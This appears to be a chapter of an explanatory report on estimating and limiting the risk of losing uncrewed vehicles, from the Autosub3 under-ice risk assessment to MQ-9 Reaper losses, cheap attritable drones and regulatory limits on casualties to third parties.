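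After 30 safe returns, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of loss is below about 10% per mission. Dividing three by the number of missions gives nearly the same answer. A vehicle with a 10% risk would have about a 65% chance of being lost in its next ten missions. To show with the same confidence that the risk is at most 2%, the owner would need 149 missions without a loss.

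Autosub3 had completed just over 40 missions by the summer of 2008, all in open water. By this calculation, its risk of loss there could have been as high as 7% per mission. The director would accept a risk of only 3% or 4% under an ice shelf, where Autosub3 had not yet run a mission.

Griffiths and Trembanis collected what data they could on other vehicles from manufacturers, operators and an insurer, to give the experts they planned to consult something to compare their estimates with. About 150 vehicles made by Hydroid, the manufacturer of the REMUS, had worked in open and coastal waters and under sea ice, and as far as Griffiths and Trembanis knew in 2007, none had been lost. One REMUS had been missing for ten months before somebody recovered it almost intact. The operators of the Seaglider, another AUV, had lost eight of their first ten vehicles during early development but only two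 of the next twelve by September 2005.

Neither record transfers easily to Autosub3. A Seaglider owner who used the loss rate of the first ten vehicles to predict losses among the next twelve would have expected to lose nine or ten. The figures also count vehicles instead of missions, so a REMUS that made one short trip in a harbour counts as much as one that worked for years. The only direct evidence about ice shelves came from the two AUVs that had gone under them before Autosub3. Both were lost, one on its first mission there and the other, Autosub2, on its second.

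### Asking experts what each fault could have done

A vehicle that has never been lost may still have had plenty of faults, and a fault that was harmless in open water might have caused its loss under ice. Because there were few losses to learn from, the Autosub team used the vehicle's fault log. Griffiths had first judged the faults alone, and critics objected that he was too close to the project. The team then recruited ten experts from outside Britain, none of whom worked for the centre. Eight answered the main questionnaire, which described 63 faults and incidents. For each one, they gave the probability that it would have led to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence in each answer from one to five.

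The risk of loss depended heavily on where the vehicle was operating. On one mission a network failure caused the vehicle to abort, and for almost seven minutes its emergency release could not communicate with the unit controlling its depth. The more optimistic experts put the chance that this would lead to a loss at 3% in open water and 73% under an ice shelf. In another fault, a recovery line came loose, wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it. The same experts were almost certain that this would have led to a loss under the shelf.

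To combine the answers, Brito and colleagues used a weighted average called a linear opinion pool:

P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈),

where each p is one expert's probability and each w is that expert's confidence rating. They also tried a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. Its drawback is that a single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other seven experts think. In open water this happened for 35 of the 63 faults, so they chose the linear pool.

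The choice of pooling method mattered because the experts disagreed widely. For one fault, in which the homing system failed and the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction, their estimates of the chance of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. The linear pool of these estimates was 48% and the logarithmic pool was 24%. Across all 63 faults, the most optimistic expert's estimates for an ice shelf averaged 7% and the most pessimistic expert's averaged 39%.

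Some of this disagreement came from misunderstanding. The crew had found a loose rudder and sternplane on deck and fixed them before launch, but two experts assumed that the fault had gone unnoticed and rated its risk much higher than the other six did. Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations that experts reconsider particular answers, but they calculated their Pine Island estimates from the first-round answers, before anyone had reconsidered. Most of the recommendations concerned unusually high answers, so corrections would probably have lowered the estimated risk. Other disagreements were genuine, and the team calculated separate results for the optimistic and pessimistic experts.

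Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, call the eight "world experts", but their experience ranged from 18 months to 20 years. Even long experience may not help much with estimating probabilities. Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that technical expertise does not make such estimates less biased. Asking the experts separately at least avoided the groupthink that can arise when a panel must agree on one answer, as the Autosub2 inquiry's panel did.

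For the desirable set of missions without sea ice, Griffiths's judgements gave a probability of loss between 54% and 80%, and the outside experts' judgements gave 53% to 86%. The two results were not fully independent, since Griffiths wrote the fault descriptions and one expert relied on a graph from his earlier work. Still, his closeness to the project does not seem to have made him much more optimistic than the outsiders.

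### Survival against distance

The team next had to turn the judgements about faults into the probability of surviving a mission of a given length. It adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to follow the survival of patients over time. In the original method a patient either dies or does not. The Autosub version replaces time with distance, and counts each fault as a fraction of a death according to the experts' combined probability. The chance of surviving to distance r is

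S(r) = the product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults that occurred before r,

where Pᵢ is the probability that fault i would have led to a loss, and nᵢ is the number of missions still running when it occurred.

In an invented example, two faults each have a 40% chance of being fatal. The first occurs at 10 km, which 20 missions reached, and multiplies the survival estimate by 1 − 0.4/20, or 0.98. The second occurs at 150 km, which only eight missions reached, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.4/8, or 0.95. The estimated chance of surviving beyond 150 km is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The later fault lowers the estimate more because fewer missions went far enough to provide evidence that the vehicle usually survives.

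By the optimists' judgements, Autosub3's chance of surviving under an ice shelf fell by about ten percentage points over the first 30 km but by only two more over the next 70 km. Many of the dangerous faults had appeared early. If the vehicle first ran 30 km in open water, where the crew could watch it and retrieve it, and showed no problems, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving the following 70 km.

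The team called this trial run the monitoring distance and planned one before every mission under the ice. To calculate the benefit of a longer run, the team replaced the stepped Kaplan-Meier curve with a smooth Weibull curve. The risk that remains after a successful trial run is 1 − S(x)/S(y), where S(y) is the chance of surviving the monitored distance y and S(x) is the chance of surviving the total distance x.

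The right length for the trial run was less certain than the overall risk. Griffiths had judged that most of the danger lay in the first 7 km, so he proposed 25 km of monitoring. The outside experts judged that the danger was spread over a greater distance, which implied almost twice as much monitoring.

### How the Pine Island plan came to meet the limit

The first estimates were far too high for all four plans. By the end of the planning, each estimate matched its limit.

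| Missions | Director's limit | First estimate, optimists to pessimists | Monitoring distance | Final estimate, optimists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km | 10% |
| Minimum set, sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km | 17% |
| Desirable set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km | 20% |
| Desirable set, sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km | 23% |

The final estimates match the director's limits so exactly because the team chose the monitoring distance to meet them. A distance of 25 km would have left the desirable set with a 30% chance of loss without sea ice and 39% with it. The team lengthened the distance until the estimates met the limits, then stopped because going further would have wasted ship time. This is a sensible way to choose a precaution, but it means the match is not evidence that either the estimates or the limits are right.

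The longer trial run was a real precaution, but other changes affected only the calculation. The final estimates used only the optimists, who for ice shelves were just two of the eight experts. The pessimists, who were in the majority, had initially estimated 86% for the desirable set without sea ice. The calculation also counted a series of successful runs that the vehicle had not yet made.

The team also removed every fault from mission 402, including two of the three most dangerous on the optimists' list, because it had redesigned the actuator it blamed for them. Dropping a fault is reasonable once engineers have understood and fixed it, but one of those two, the network failure, was logged only as "possibly" a side effect of actuator or motor problems. Repairs can also introduce new faults. On mission 415, a new design of actuator motor and gearbox overheated and seized on its first use,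 leaving the vehicle circling at depth. The team did keep that fault in the calculation.

An owner reading only the final column would not have known how much depended on these choices. A range would have been more useful to the director, with the pessimists' estimate recalculated after the same repairs and trial run.

### The 2009 campaign

When the ship arrived at Pine Island Bay there was, unusually, no sea ice. The team decided to run the minimum set of missions and then the desirable set. Brito and Griffiths describe each mission in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. After a test in open water, the vehicle made three successful trips 30 km into the cavity beneath the glacier and back. The first trip began with a two-hour test, after which the team retrieved and checked the data. The vehicle normally travels about 12 km in two hours, well short of the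 planned 43 km unless the team also counted the run up to the ice.

On the next mission, number 431, the vehicle was supposed to travel 60 km under the ice. Its collision avoidance failed, and it hit the ice 55 km from the edge. The impact damaged its nose and some of its instruments, but it returned on its own to the meeting point in open water. It had also detected a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, a discovery that was very important for understanding how water moves beneath the glacier.

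The scientists asked for two more missions to study the ridge, each covering about 100 km under the ice. The damage was easy to repair, but the team had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again. Three of the centre's own experts assessed the new faults and gave the collision a 58% chance of causing a loss. Using those judgements, the team estimated the risk of loss at about 5% for each mission, or 9% for both, after a monitored run of 48 km. The director authorised both missions. After another test in open water, Autosub3 completed them and returned. It travelled 510 km under the ice shelf over the whole campaign.

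The 9% was probably too low. Brito and Griffiths give the curve they used as a Weibull distribution with a scale of 3,055 km and a shape of 0.5716, so that

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716).

This gives a risk of 4.7% between 48 km and 100 km, which matches their figure. But a vehicle that runs 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice has travelled 148 km. The same curve gives a risk of about 8% between 48 km and 148 km for each mission, and 15% for both. The director had accepted 20% for the full desirable set and might well have authorised the missions at 15% too. But if the team counted distance the same way before the campaign, its 20% estimate was also too low.

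The collision, the most serious event of the campaign, also showed that neither the fault log nor the main precaution, a trial run in open water, was well suited to catching this kind of danger. All the faults in the original log had occurred in open water, where a vehicle has no ice above it to hit. A trial run there can catch faults already in the vehicle, such as a bad connection or a badly fitted part. However long it lasts, it cannot test for collisions with ice, and the crew learns little from it about how the vehicle will behave in a narrowing gap between ice and seabed.

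Autosub3's survival is only weak evidence of whether the estimate was accurate. The vehicle had an 80% chance of returning if the true risk of the campaign was 20%, and still had a 50% chance if the true risk was 50%. Someone who had considered both figures equally likely beforehand should afterwards favour the lower one by only 8 to 5.

### What the fault log leaves out

Critics objected that the Autosub statistics came from one vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis replied that a thorough study of a single vehicle's life has merit, and for this purpose they have a good case, because an average over many different AUVs would hide the particular weaknesses of the one about to go under the ice. The drawback is a small sample, in which one or two bad faults can shift the whole curve, as the removal of mission 402 illustrates. Engineers also modify the vehicle over time, so its past record only partly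 describes the current machine.

The rate of faults can mislead too. Autosub3 had a fault about every 32 km, compared with every 42 km for Autosub2. Brito and Griffiths attribute the difference to the severe tests Autosub3 went through, as most of its campaigns aimed to improve its reliability. An owner who tests a vehicle hard will record more faults, and could estimate a higher chance of loss for a machine that is actually more reliable. The expert judgements correct for this only partly, by giving trivial faults little weight.

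People cause some of the faults, and the log does not always make this clear. Human error accounted for 10% of Autosub3's faults and 22% of Autosub2's. Yet the actuator that burned out on mission 415 may have failed partly because its current limit was set to 3 amps instead of 0.3. Someone had also tied its wiring tightly to the case and covered it with tape, which trapped the heat. Replacing the actuator does not change the working habits that contributed to the damage. If the next campaign has a tighter schedule or a less experienced crew, its risk may be higher than the log indicates, and a questionnaire about past faults has no obvious place to record that.

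Estimating risk by distance also suits some dangers better than others. Ships' crews have damaged AUVs beyond repair while launching or recovering them, often enough that some insurers wanted owners to share the risk during those stages. That danger grows with the number of launches, however short the missions are. A vehicle is also still at risk after it has finished its work. In *Reliability Case Notes No. 10. Board of Inquiry*, Brito (2015) investigated the stranding of an AutoNaut, an unmanned surface vessel, which had met all the objectives in its mission plan before it ran aground on the Plymouth coast in November 2014.

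### Reusing the judgements in other conditions

The centre used its process again when Autosub3 returned to Pine Island Glacier in 2013. In November 2014 it held a workshop in Southampton to estimate the likelihood of losing a newer vehicle, Autosub Long Range, during a science project in the north-east Atlantic (Brito, 2015, *Reliability Case Notes No. 9. Autosub Long Range risk assessment report*). Gathering experts for every new vehicle and destination takes a lot of time. The original questionnaire alone took three to four hours to complete, and it covered only one set of conditions for each of the four environments.

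Risk under sea ice is especially hard to predict because the ice varies so much. Griffiths and Brito (2008), in *Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, point out that the risk also depends on how well the support ship can break ice, since a vehicle trapped under thin ice is in little danger if the ship can reach it. They proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a table of probabilities.

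Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, develop the idea further. They start from the experts' judgement of each fault when ice up to two metres thick covers half the sea and the ship can break it slowly. The user then enters the ice thickness, ice cover and class of ship expected on the new mission. The network calculates how much these change the danger to the vehicle and the ship's ability to rescue it, and gives each fault a new probability of loss. Those probabilities go back into the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

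This saves the experts from answering the same 63 questions for every combination of ice and ship. It also makes the reasoning easier to inspect, because someone who disagrees can point to a particular table. But the probabilities in those tables also come from experts, so the network applies their judgement to more cases without adding new losses or safe returns to test it against. The original conditions must also be close enough to the new ones. Brito and Griffiths warn, for instance, against starting from a judgement about open water when the mission will be somewhere quite different.

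### When the owner can move the limit

When the first estimates for Pine Island came out too high, the team changed its plans and its calculation but kept the director's limits. An owner under more pressure could have raised the limits, since the owner alone decides how much risk to accept. Sometimes this would be right, because a more valuable mission justifies a higher chance of loss. The discovery of the ridge, for example, made further missions more valuable.

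A limit is more useful if the owner writes it down before seeing the estimate and has to give a reason for changing it afterwards. The owner and the team should likewise settle in advance which experts and which faults the estimate will count, so that neither is tempted to pick the version that lets the ship sail. For the desirable set without sea ice, the team lowered the estimated probability of loss from a range of 53–86% to 20% without changing the limit, partly by adding a real precaution and partly by choosing which experts and faults to count.

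The owner also has to decide what period the limit covers. Five campaigns in a row, each with a 20% chance of losing the vehicle, carry a 67% chance of losing it overall. Each campaign would still pass the test, because risks the vehicle has already survived don't count against the next one. The director of an institute with one vehicle and several groups of scientists waiting to use it may therefore need a second limit for the whole programme. Otherwise the first groups can take so much risk that the vehicle is likely to be lost before the others have had a turn.

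## Loss rates that fleets have run at

Autosub3's owner had one vehicle and had never lost it, so the team had to ask experts how likely a loss was. The US Air Force has lost dozens of MQ-9 Reapers, which are large drones that carry cameras and missiles, can fly for more than 24 hours and are controlled by a crew on the ground. The Air Force can calculate a loss rate from these losses, but the rate still depends on which losses it counts and what it divides them by.

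### Hours, missions and shares of a fleet

Air Force Times (2024) reported that the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft had 2.91 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours in fiscal year 2023, the highest rate since 2016, when it was 3.58. An accident counts as serious if it destroys an aircraft, kills or permanently disables someone, or costs at least $2.5m. The rate therefore includes some aircraft that were repaired and flew again.

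An owner can convert the hourly rate into a risk per mission. At the 2023 rate, a 24-hour flight has a chance of a serious accident of

24 × 2.91/100,000 ≈ 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

Flying hours are a better measure for dangers that last the whole flight, such as a worn engine part, than for landings, which happen once per flight regardless of its length. A U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin therefore defines accident probability per flying hour or per flight. It also requires a figure for expected future losses, meaning the average cost over a stated period. A fleet that flies 200,000 hours at the 2023 rate can expect about six serious accidents. If each one destroyed a $16m aircraft, the expected loss would be about $93m.

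Yearly totals are simpler but harder to interpret. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*, accidents destroyed nearly 4.6 Reapers a year between 2015 and 2021, and six in 2023. Without the hours flown, those totals don't show whether the Reaper had become less reliable or the Air Force had used it more. Losses stated as a share of the fleet have the same weakness as the Seaglider figures, since they don't account for how much work each vehicle did.

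### Accidents, enemy fire and deliberate destruction

Owners need to count accidents and enemy action separately because the remedies are different. The Reaper that lost its propeller crashed in the Mediterranean in 2024. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, suspected a ring inside the gearbox. The ring was due for replacement after about 1,500 hours and may have worn out early. Replacing it sooner would make Reapers safer wherever they fly, but it would not protect them from missiles.

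The mix of causes can also change quickly. An early tally in Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 75 Air Force aircraft lost in the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, including 48 Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. Direct contact with the enemy caused only seven of the 75 losses, at least one of them a crewed A-10, so at least 42 of the Predators were lost to other causes. An owner relying on that record would have badly underestimated the danger of sending Reapers within range of Iran's air defences.

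Some losses are hard to classify. In August 2025 a damaged wire in a Reaper's fuel system stopped its engine during a mission in the Middle East. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the pilot glided the $23m aircraft for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing that buckled the landing gear. US forces then destroyed it instead of recovering it, so the loss was partly accidental and partly deliberate. Other losses take time to classify. When the Air Force lost several drones over Yemen in 2025, a defence official told Fortune (2025) that hostile fire was the likely cause but that investigations were still under way.

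Drones expended deliberately should be counted separately from other losses. A one-way attack drone that hits its target is destroyed, but it did what its owner bought it to do. If it were counted with the drones that crashed on the way, a unit that hit more targets would appear to waste more drones.

### The Reaper over Iran and Yemen

In April 2026, Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* counted at least 35 lost Reaper drones. Iran had brought down 16 since the war began that February, Yemen's Houthi rebels had shot down seven in spring 2025, and 12 had crashed in accidents since 2021. The Air Force had owned 230 in September 2024. The 35 losses equal 15% of that fleet, but they span about five years, while the fleet count is from a single date.

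Later counts are higher. Three US officials said at least 45 Reapers had been lost in the Iran war alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). A fourth official said some of those had crashed after the communications link to their operators failed. The Washington Times (2026) had reported the same minimum two months earlier, but only by coincidence, because it added 28 losses over Iran to 17 Houthi shootdowns since 2017.

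The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists 45 Reapers among 81 aircraft lost or damaged in the war. The number comes from the same three officials, so the report does not independently confirm it. The report also warns that the totals may change because of classification, continuing combat and questions of attribution.

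The 25% in the Inquirer's headline is the share lost from a pre-war fleet of about 185 Reapers, 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps. The Marines had lost none, so the Air Force had lost about 27% of its Reapers.

Fleet size alone would be a poor guide to these losses. The Air Force's Reaper fleet shrank from 230 to 165 between September 2024 and the start of the war. Even if every Houthi shootdown and every accident in the two published counts had happened in those 17 months, they would account for only 29 of the 65 aircraft that left the fleet. The Air Force presumably retired or transferred many of the others. It was already 24 aircraft short of its minimum of 189 when the war began, and by May 2026 it had about 135, or 54 too few.

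By a rough calculation, the Reaper fleet's loss rate during the war was seven times the 2023 rate for serious accidents. Air Force Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators in May that the fleet could still supply its 56 "combat lines", surveillance orbits that run around the clock, according to Air Force Times (2026). If each line keeps one Reaper in the air, the whole fleet flew about 223,000 hours between the start of the war on 28 February and the report of 45 losses on 13 August. That is about 20 losses per 100,000 hours.

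Most of those lines were probably nowhere near Iran, so the loss rate near Iran was probably higher. If a quarter of the flying took place within reach of Iranian weapons, the rate there was about 80 per 100,000 hours, and a 24-hour mission had about a 2% chance of ending in a loss. The one-quarter share is an assumption, but the resulting risk is of the same order as the 3% or 4% per mission that Autosub3's director accepted under the ice. Unlike him, the Air Force had more aircraft to send the next day.

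### What a lost Reaper costs

Published prices for a Reaper differ by a factor of almost four. Task & Purpose gives about $16m from a 2020 contract and $28m from a Congressional Research Service estimate. Air Force accident reports value lost aircraft at $13m to $26m. The Inquirer uses the Air Force's range of $30m to $50m, which depends on the sensors and weapons aboard. Losing 45 aircraft costs $720m at the contract price and $1.35bn at $30m each.

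These prices are little help if the owner can't buy a replacement. General Atomics closed the production line for this version in 2025, and The War Zone reported that the company had fewer than ten left to sell. A newer version costs about $30m, but the Air Force says it cannot afford many. The Air Force entered the war with about 2.9 Reapers for each combat line and had 2.4 by May. As the spares run out, each loss brings it closer to leaving a line empty, so each remaining Reaper is worth more to it even though the price has not changed.

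### A successor that the Air Force can afford to lose

Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernisation officer, said of the Reapers in September, "We are going through them at a rate that is concerning to us." The Air Force now wants a successor that is attritable, meaning cheap enough that it plans to lose some in use. It expects to reuse the rest, unlike expendable machines, which make only one trip.

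The Pentagon opened a competition for this aircraft, the Massed Modular Aircraft, in July. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*, describes the aim as a drone that can fly in large enough numbers to overwhelm the enemy's defences despite losses. Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026) reports that it must carry at least 2,800 pounds and fly 8,000 nautical miles one way. Early versions will use proven technology to keep the price down. Niemi argued that the Reaper's speed, altitude and range were decades old and that its value was not in the airframe.

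He put the price at about $10m and said the Air Force would probably field at least 180. Its civilian head, Troy Meink, has since spoken of 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032 if Congress provides the money, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028*. General Atomics, which is bidding for the contract and has an interest in selling aircraft sooner, objects that a successor will not ease the immediate shortage. It is right, because a replacement due in 2029 cannot cover a combat line in 2026.

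The $10m also excludes sensors, weapons and other equipment, whereas the $50m for a Reaper includes a full sensor package. Much of the fivefold difference in price may therefore be equipment that the new aircraft will need too. A modular design could help if crews can leave the expensive sensors off flights that don't need them.

### Where the cheap machine stops being the better buy

A low price is worth having only if the machine gets enough work done before its owner loses it. For a reusable machine,

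cost per completed mission = (running cost + chance of loss × price)/chance of completing the mission.

Two hypothetical drones each cost $100,000 per mission to run. The durable one costs $30m fully equipped and completes 95% of its missions, while the fragile one costs $10m and completes 80%.

| | Chance of loss per mission | Cost per completed mission |
|---|---|---|
| Durable drone, quiet skies | 0.1% | $137,000 |
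| Fragile drone, quiet skies | 0.5% | $188,000 |
| Durable drone, defended skies | 2% | $737,000 |
| Fragile drone, defended skies | 3% | $500,000 |

The durable drone is the better buy in undefended airspace, where most losses come from the drone's own faults. In defended airspace it is still lost less often than the fragile drone, but each loss costs three times as much, so the fragile drone is the better buy there.

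The durable drone would be cheaper again if enemy fire destroyed the fragile one on more than 4.9% of its missions while the durable one's risk stayed at 2%. The fragile drone costs a third as much, but it is the better buy only up to about two and a half times the durable drone's loss rate, because it also fails to complete more of its missions. Added equipment can also erase the fragile drone's advantage. At a 3% chance of loss, it stops being the better buy once its full price passes about $16.3m. Fitting it with $10m of sensors would raise its cost per completed mission to $875,000.

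The comparison leaves out the risk to people on the ground. In the example's defended airspace, the fragile drone crashes 50% more often per mission than the durable one, and it needs more missions to do the same work. Over an inhabited area, the owner would have to add the expected harm from those extra crashes to the fragile drone's cost before deciding that it is cheap.

### Small drones in Ukraine

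Ukraine's forces use small drones on a much larger scale. They were losing up to 10,000 a month, according to a widely repeated figure. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, took the figure from a Business Insider article, which attributes it only to reports from the start of the drone war. In the same article, a US Army officer mentions a price of $2,000 for a small drone. At that price, 10,000 drones would cost $20m, which is less than many estimates for one Reaper.

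The figure of 10,000 lost drones can't be converted to a loss rate without the number of drones in use or flights made. It also combines attack drones that hit their targets with drones that crashed, lost their signal or were shot down. If 3,000 of the 10,000 had hit their targets, those would count as ammunition used, and only the other 7,000 would be failures.

A second common figure is that about 30% of the drones launched in Ukraine reach their targets. It comes from the same officer, Major Wolf Amacker, who heads the drone systems and tactics branch at the US Army's Aviation Center of Excellence. He added that many of the drones that arrive have little effect. UNIAN's summary gives no data for his estimate. El HuffPost's *Solo el 30% de los drones lanzados en Ucrania llega al objetivo* repeats the figure but appears to draw on the same article, so it adds no support.

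Some support comes from a Ukrainian drone commander with the call sign Lex, quoted by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Lex had heard that pilots normally succeed 30–35% of the time, and he put his own unit's rate at almost 50%. The first number is hearsay and could come from the same source as Amacker's, and the second is a commander's estimate of his own unit. Together they make a success rate of about a third plausible, but they are weak evidence for anything more exact.

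An attack drone never comes back, so its cost per arrival is its price divided by its chance of arriving. A $2,000 drone with a 30% chance costs about $6,700 per arrival, and a $5,000 drone would have to arrive at least 75% of the time to match that. Better crews can be worth as much as better drones, since a unit that gets 50% of the same $2,000 drones through lowers the cost per arrival to $4,000.

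### Training soldiers to expect crashes

Soldiers learn less when they are too careful with cheap drones. Lieutenant Colonel Ben Irwin-Clark, who commands the 1st Battalion of Britain's Irish Guards, said that his soldiers at first covered their drones in bubble wrap and avoided flying them, which made the training unrealistic. They now fly the drones through an obstacle course, often crash into its nets, and repair what they can in their own workshop.

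The US Army teaches a similar attitude. Rachel Martin, who directs one of its drone courses, told Business Insider that drones crash, that soldiers should learn from it and move on, and that nobody should intimidate them over it. According to *The Dawn of the Drone Wars*, published by MOAA, an association of American military officers, the Pentagon has set aside an initial $1.1bn to buy about 300,000 small attack drones by the end of 2027. That is less than $3,700 per drone, even if all the money goes on hardware. The programme also aims to train senior officers to overcome a "risk-aversion culture" in buying drones and training with them.

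A fleet that accepts crashes can still try to prevent the avoidable ones. Amacker wants beginners to spend 20 to 30 hours on a $20 video game before they fly a $2,000 drone. Avoiding one crash saves enough to buy 100 copies of the game. Beginners also learn much the same about steering from a simulated crash as from a real one, though a simulated crash can't teach a soldier to repair a broken rotor.

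This attitude is sensible on a range where the drones hit nets, but it would be dangerous if soldiers carried it over to flights above a road or a village, where losing the drone may be the least of the harm from a crash. An army can tell its soldiers not to worry about the equipment and still investigate every crash near a person.

### Whether cheap machines make operators bolder

Because a drone carries no crew, a commander may send it on missions that would be too dangerous for a crewed aircraft. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general who used to oversee drone pilots, told Task & Purpose he was in favour of this: "Send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday."

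He was comparing the Reaper losses with the rescue that followed the loss of an F-15E fighter over Iran in April. President Trump said the operation involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. During the search, US forces also deliberately destroyed two of their own MC-130J transport aircraft, worth more than $100m each. Losing a crewed aircraft therefore also endangers the people who go to rescue its crew, while a lost Reaper has no crew to rescue.

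Owners who are willing to risk a machine can also do too little to protect it. General Atomics sells pods that protect a Reaper with flares, radar decoys and jammers, but Cantwell said that nobody had thought them worth the money before the war. That was probably right for flights over undefended country. Near Iran, the same decision could be an expensive mistake, because a pod that halved a 2% chance of losing a $30m aircraft would save an average of $300,000 a flight.

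The war is poor evidence that commanders took more risks because aircraft had no crew. The Air Force kept all 56 combat lines going while its fleet shrank. It may have done so because no crews were at risk, but commanders also badly needed the surveillance. They sent crewed aircraft into danger as well. Enemy fire destroyed an A-10, and ground fire damaged an F-35 over Iran.

Some also argue that drones make conflict less likely to escalate. A government that loses a drone has no dead or captured crew to answer for, so it may feel less pressure to retaliate. The Reaper losses are not a test of this either, because the United States and Iran were already at war when the drones were lost.

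Both effects could be real, and the balance depends on how many extra missions the drones fly. Suppose a country in a tense border dispute sends ten crewed flights a year near its neighbour. Each has a 2% chance of being shot down, and half of such losses would lead to retaliation, so the country can expect 0.1 retaliations a year. With drones, only a fifth of the losses would lead to retaliation, but commanders send 40 flights instead of ten, so the expected number rises to 0.16. Drones would reduce the danger of escalation only if commanders sent fewer than 25 flights a year.

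## Limits on the risk to people outside the operation

An air force can decide how many Reaper drones it is willing to lose, but the people living under their routes have no say in that decision. Regulators protect such third parties by limiting the number of casualties an operation can be expected to cause, regardless of the machine's value.

### American limits for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. It allows a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches, and the chance of injuring any particular member of the public is at most one in a million. Both limits cover debris, explosions and toxic gas. They appear in *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations.

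Each limit rules out some risks that the other would allow. Suppose a launch exposes each of a town's 50,000 people to a risk of one in 10 million. Each person's risk is well within the individual limit, but the expected casualties come to 0.005, which is 50 times the collective limit. Now suppose the rocket passes close to a farmhouse, where each of three residents has a one in 100,000 chance of injury. The expected casualties come to 0.00003, which is within the collective limit, but each resident faces ten times the risk that the individual limit allows. The FAA accepts a risk that high only for people working on neighbouring operations.

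Expected casualties are the same for one large accident as for many small ones with the same total, so the FAA adds a separate requirement, based on conditional expected casualties, for failures that could hurt many people at once.

### The chance that a falling drone injures someone

A drone injures someone on the ground if it fails in flight, comes down where a person is, and hits hard enough to do harm. An analyst can estimate the risk by multiplying four quantities:

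expected casualties per flight hour = F × A × D × K,

where F is the number of crashes per hour, A is the area in which a crash would hit a person, D is the number of people per unit of area, and K is the chance that a hit causes serious injury or death.

Take an invented drone that is three metres across and crashes once in 10,000 hours, so that F is 0.0001. If it falls straight down, it hits anyone whose body overlaps its outline. Allowing 0.3 metres for half the width of a person, A is a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres, or about 10 square metres. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, D is 0.001 people per square metre, so each crash hits an average of 0.01 people. Multiplying by F gives

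0.0001 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one person hit per million flight hours. If everyone is outdoors and every hit causes a serious injury, that is also one casualty per million hours. If 80% of people are under roofs strong enough to stop the drone, the figure falls to 0.2.

The risk depends on how the drone comes down as well as on its size. A winged drone of the same width might glide in at an angle of 10 degrees, travelling about 10 metres forward as it descends the last 1.8 metres, the height of a tall person. It would sweep roughly 47 square metres instead of 10, so the risk would be nearly five times as high.

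The equation counts only people the drone hits directly. An analyst has to add other dangers separately, such as a pile-up on a busy road, a battery fire or a crash into a fuel tank.

### What each precaution changes

Writing the risk as a product lets readers compare precautions. Each row of the table changes one thing about the drone or its route and keeps everything else the same as in the suburb example.

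| Precaution | Change in the equation | Casualties per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.0 |
| A route over 100 people per square kilometre | D falls to a tenth | 0.1 |
| A parachute that opens nine times in ten | K falls to 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A smaller, lighter drone | A falls to 3.5 square metres and K to 0.5 | 0.17 |
| One crash per 100,000 hours | F falls to a tenth | 0.1 |

The parachute figure assumes that the parachute fails to open one time in ten, that every hit causes a serious injury when it fails, and that one hit in ten does when it opens. K is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19. More than half of the remaining risk comes from failures to open, so the operator would gain more by making the parachute open reliably than by fitting a larger one.

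A quieter route may be longer. If the detour doubles the flight time, expected casualties per delivery fall to a fifth instead of a tenth.

Combining the quieter route with the parachute would reduce the rate to 0.019 casualties per million hours if the two worked independently, but they may not. On a windy day, a drone descending by parachute from 100 metres at five metres per second could drift 200 metres, far enough to carry it from an empty field to a road. An electrical fault that stops the motors might also prevent the parachute from opening.

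### The limit on military test ranges

American military test ranges have used this kind of calculation for experimental drones. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), an advisory standard, sets a limit of less than one expected casualty per million flight hours. The estimate depends on the drone's chance of crashing, its size, its energy on impact, its route and the population below. The hypothetical drone over the suburb would narrowly fail, because its expected casualties come to one per million flight hours before accounting for shelter.

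The limit is hard for a large aircraft to meet. Assuming each crash swept 500 square metres, a drone that crashed at the US Air Force's 2023 accident rate of 2.91 per 100,000 hours could meet the limit only over land with fewer than about 69 people per square kilometre.

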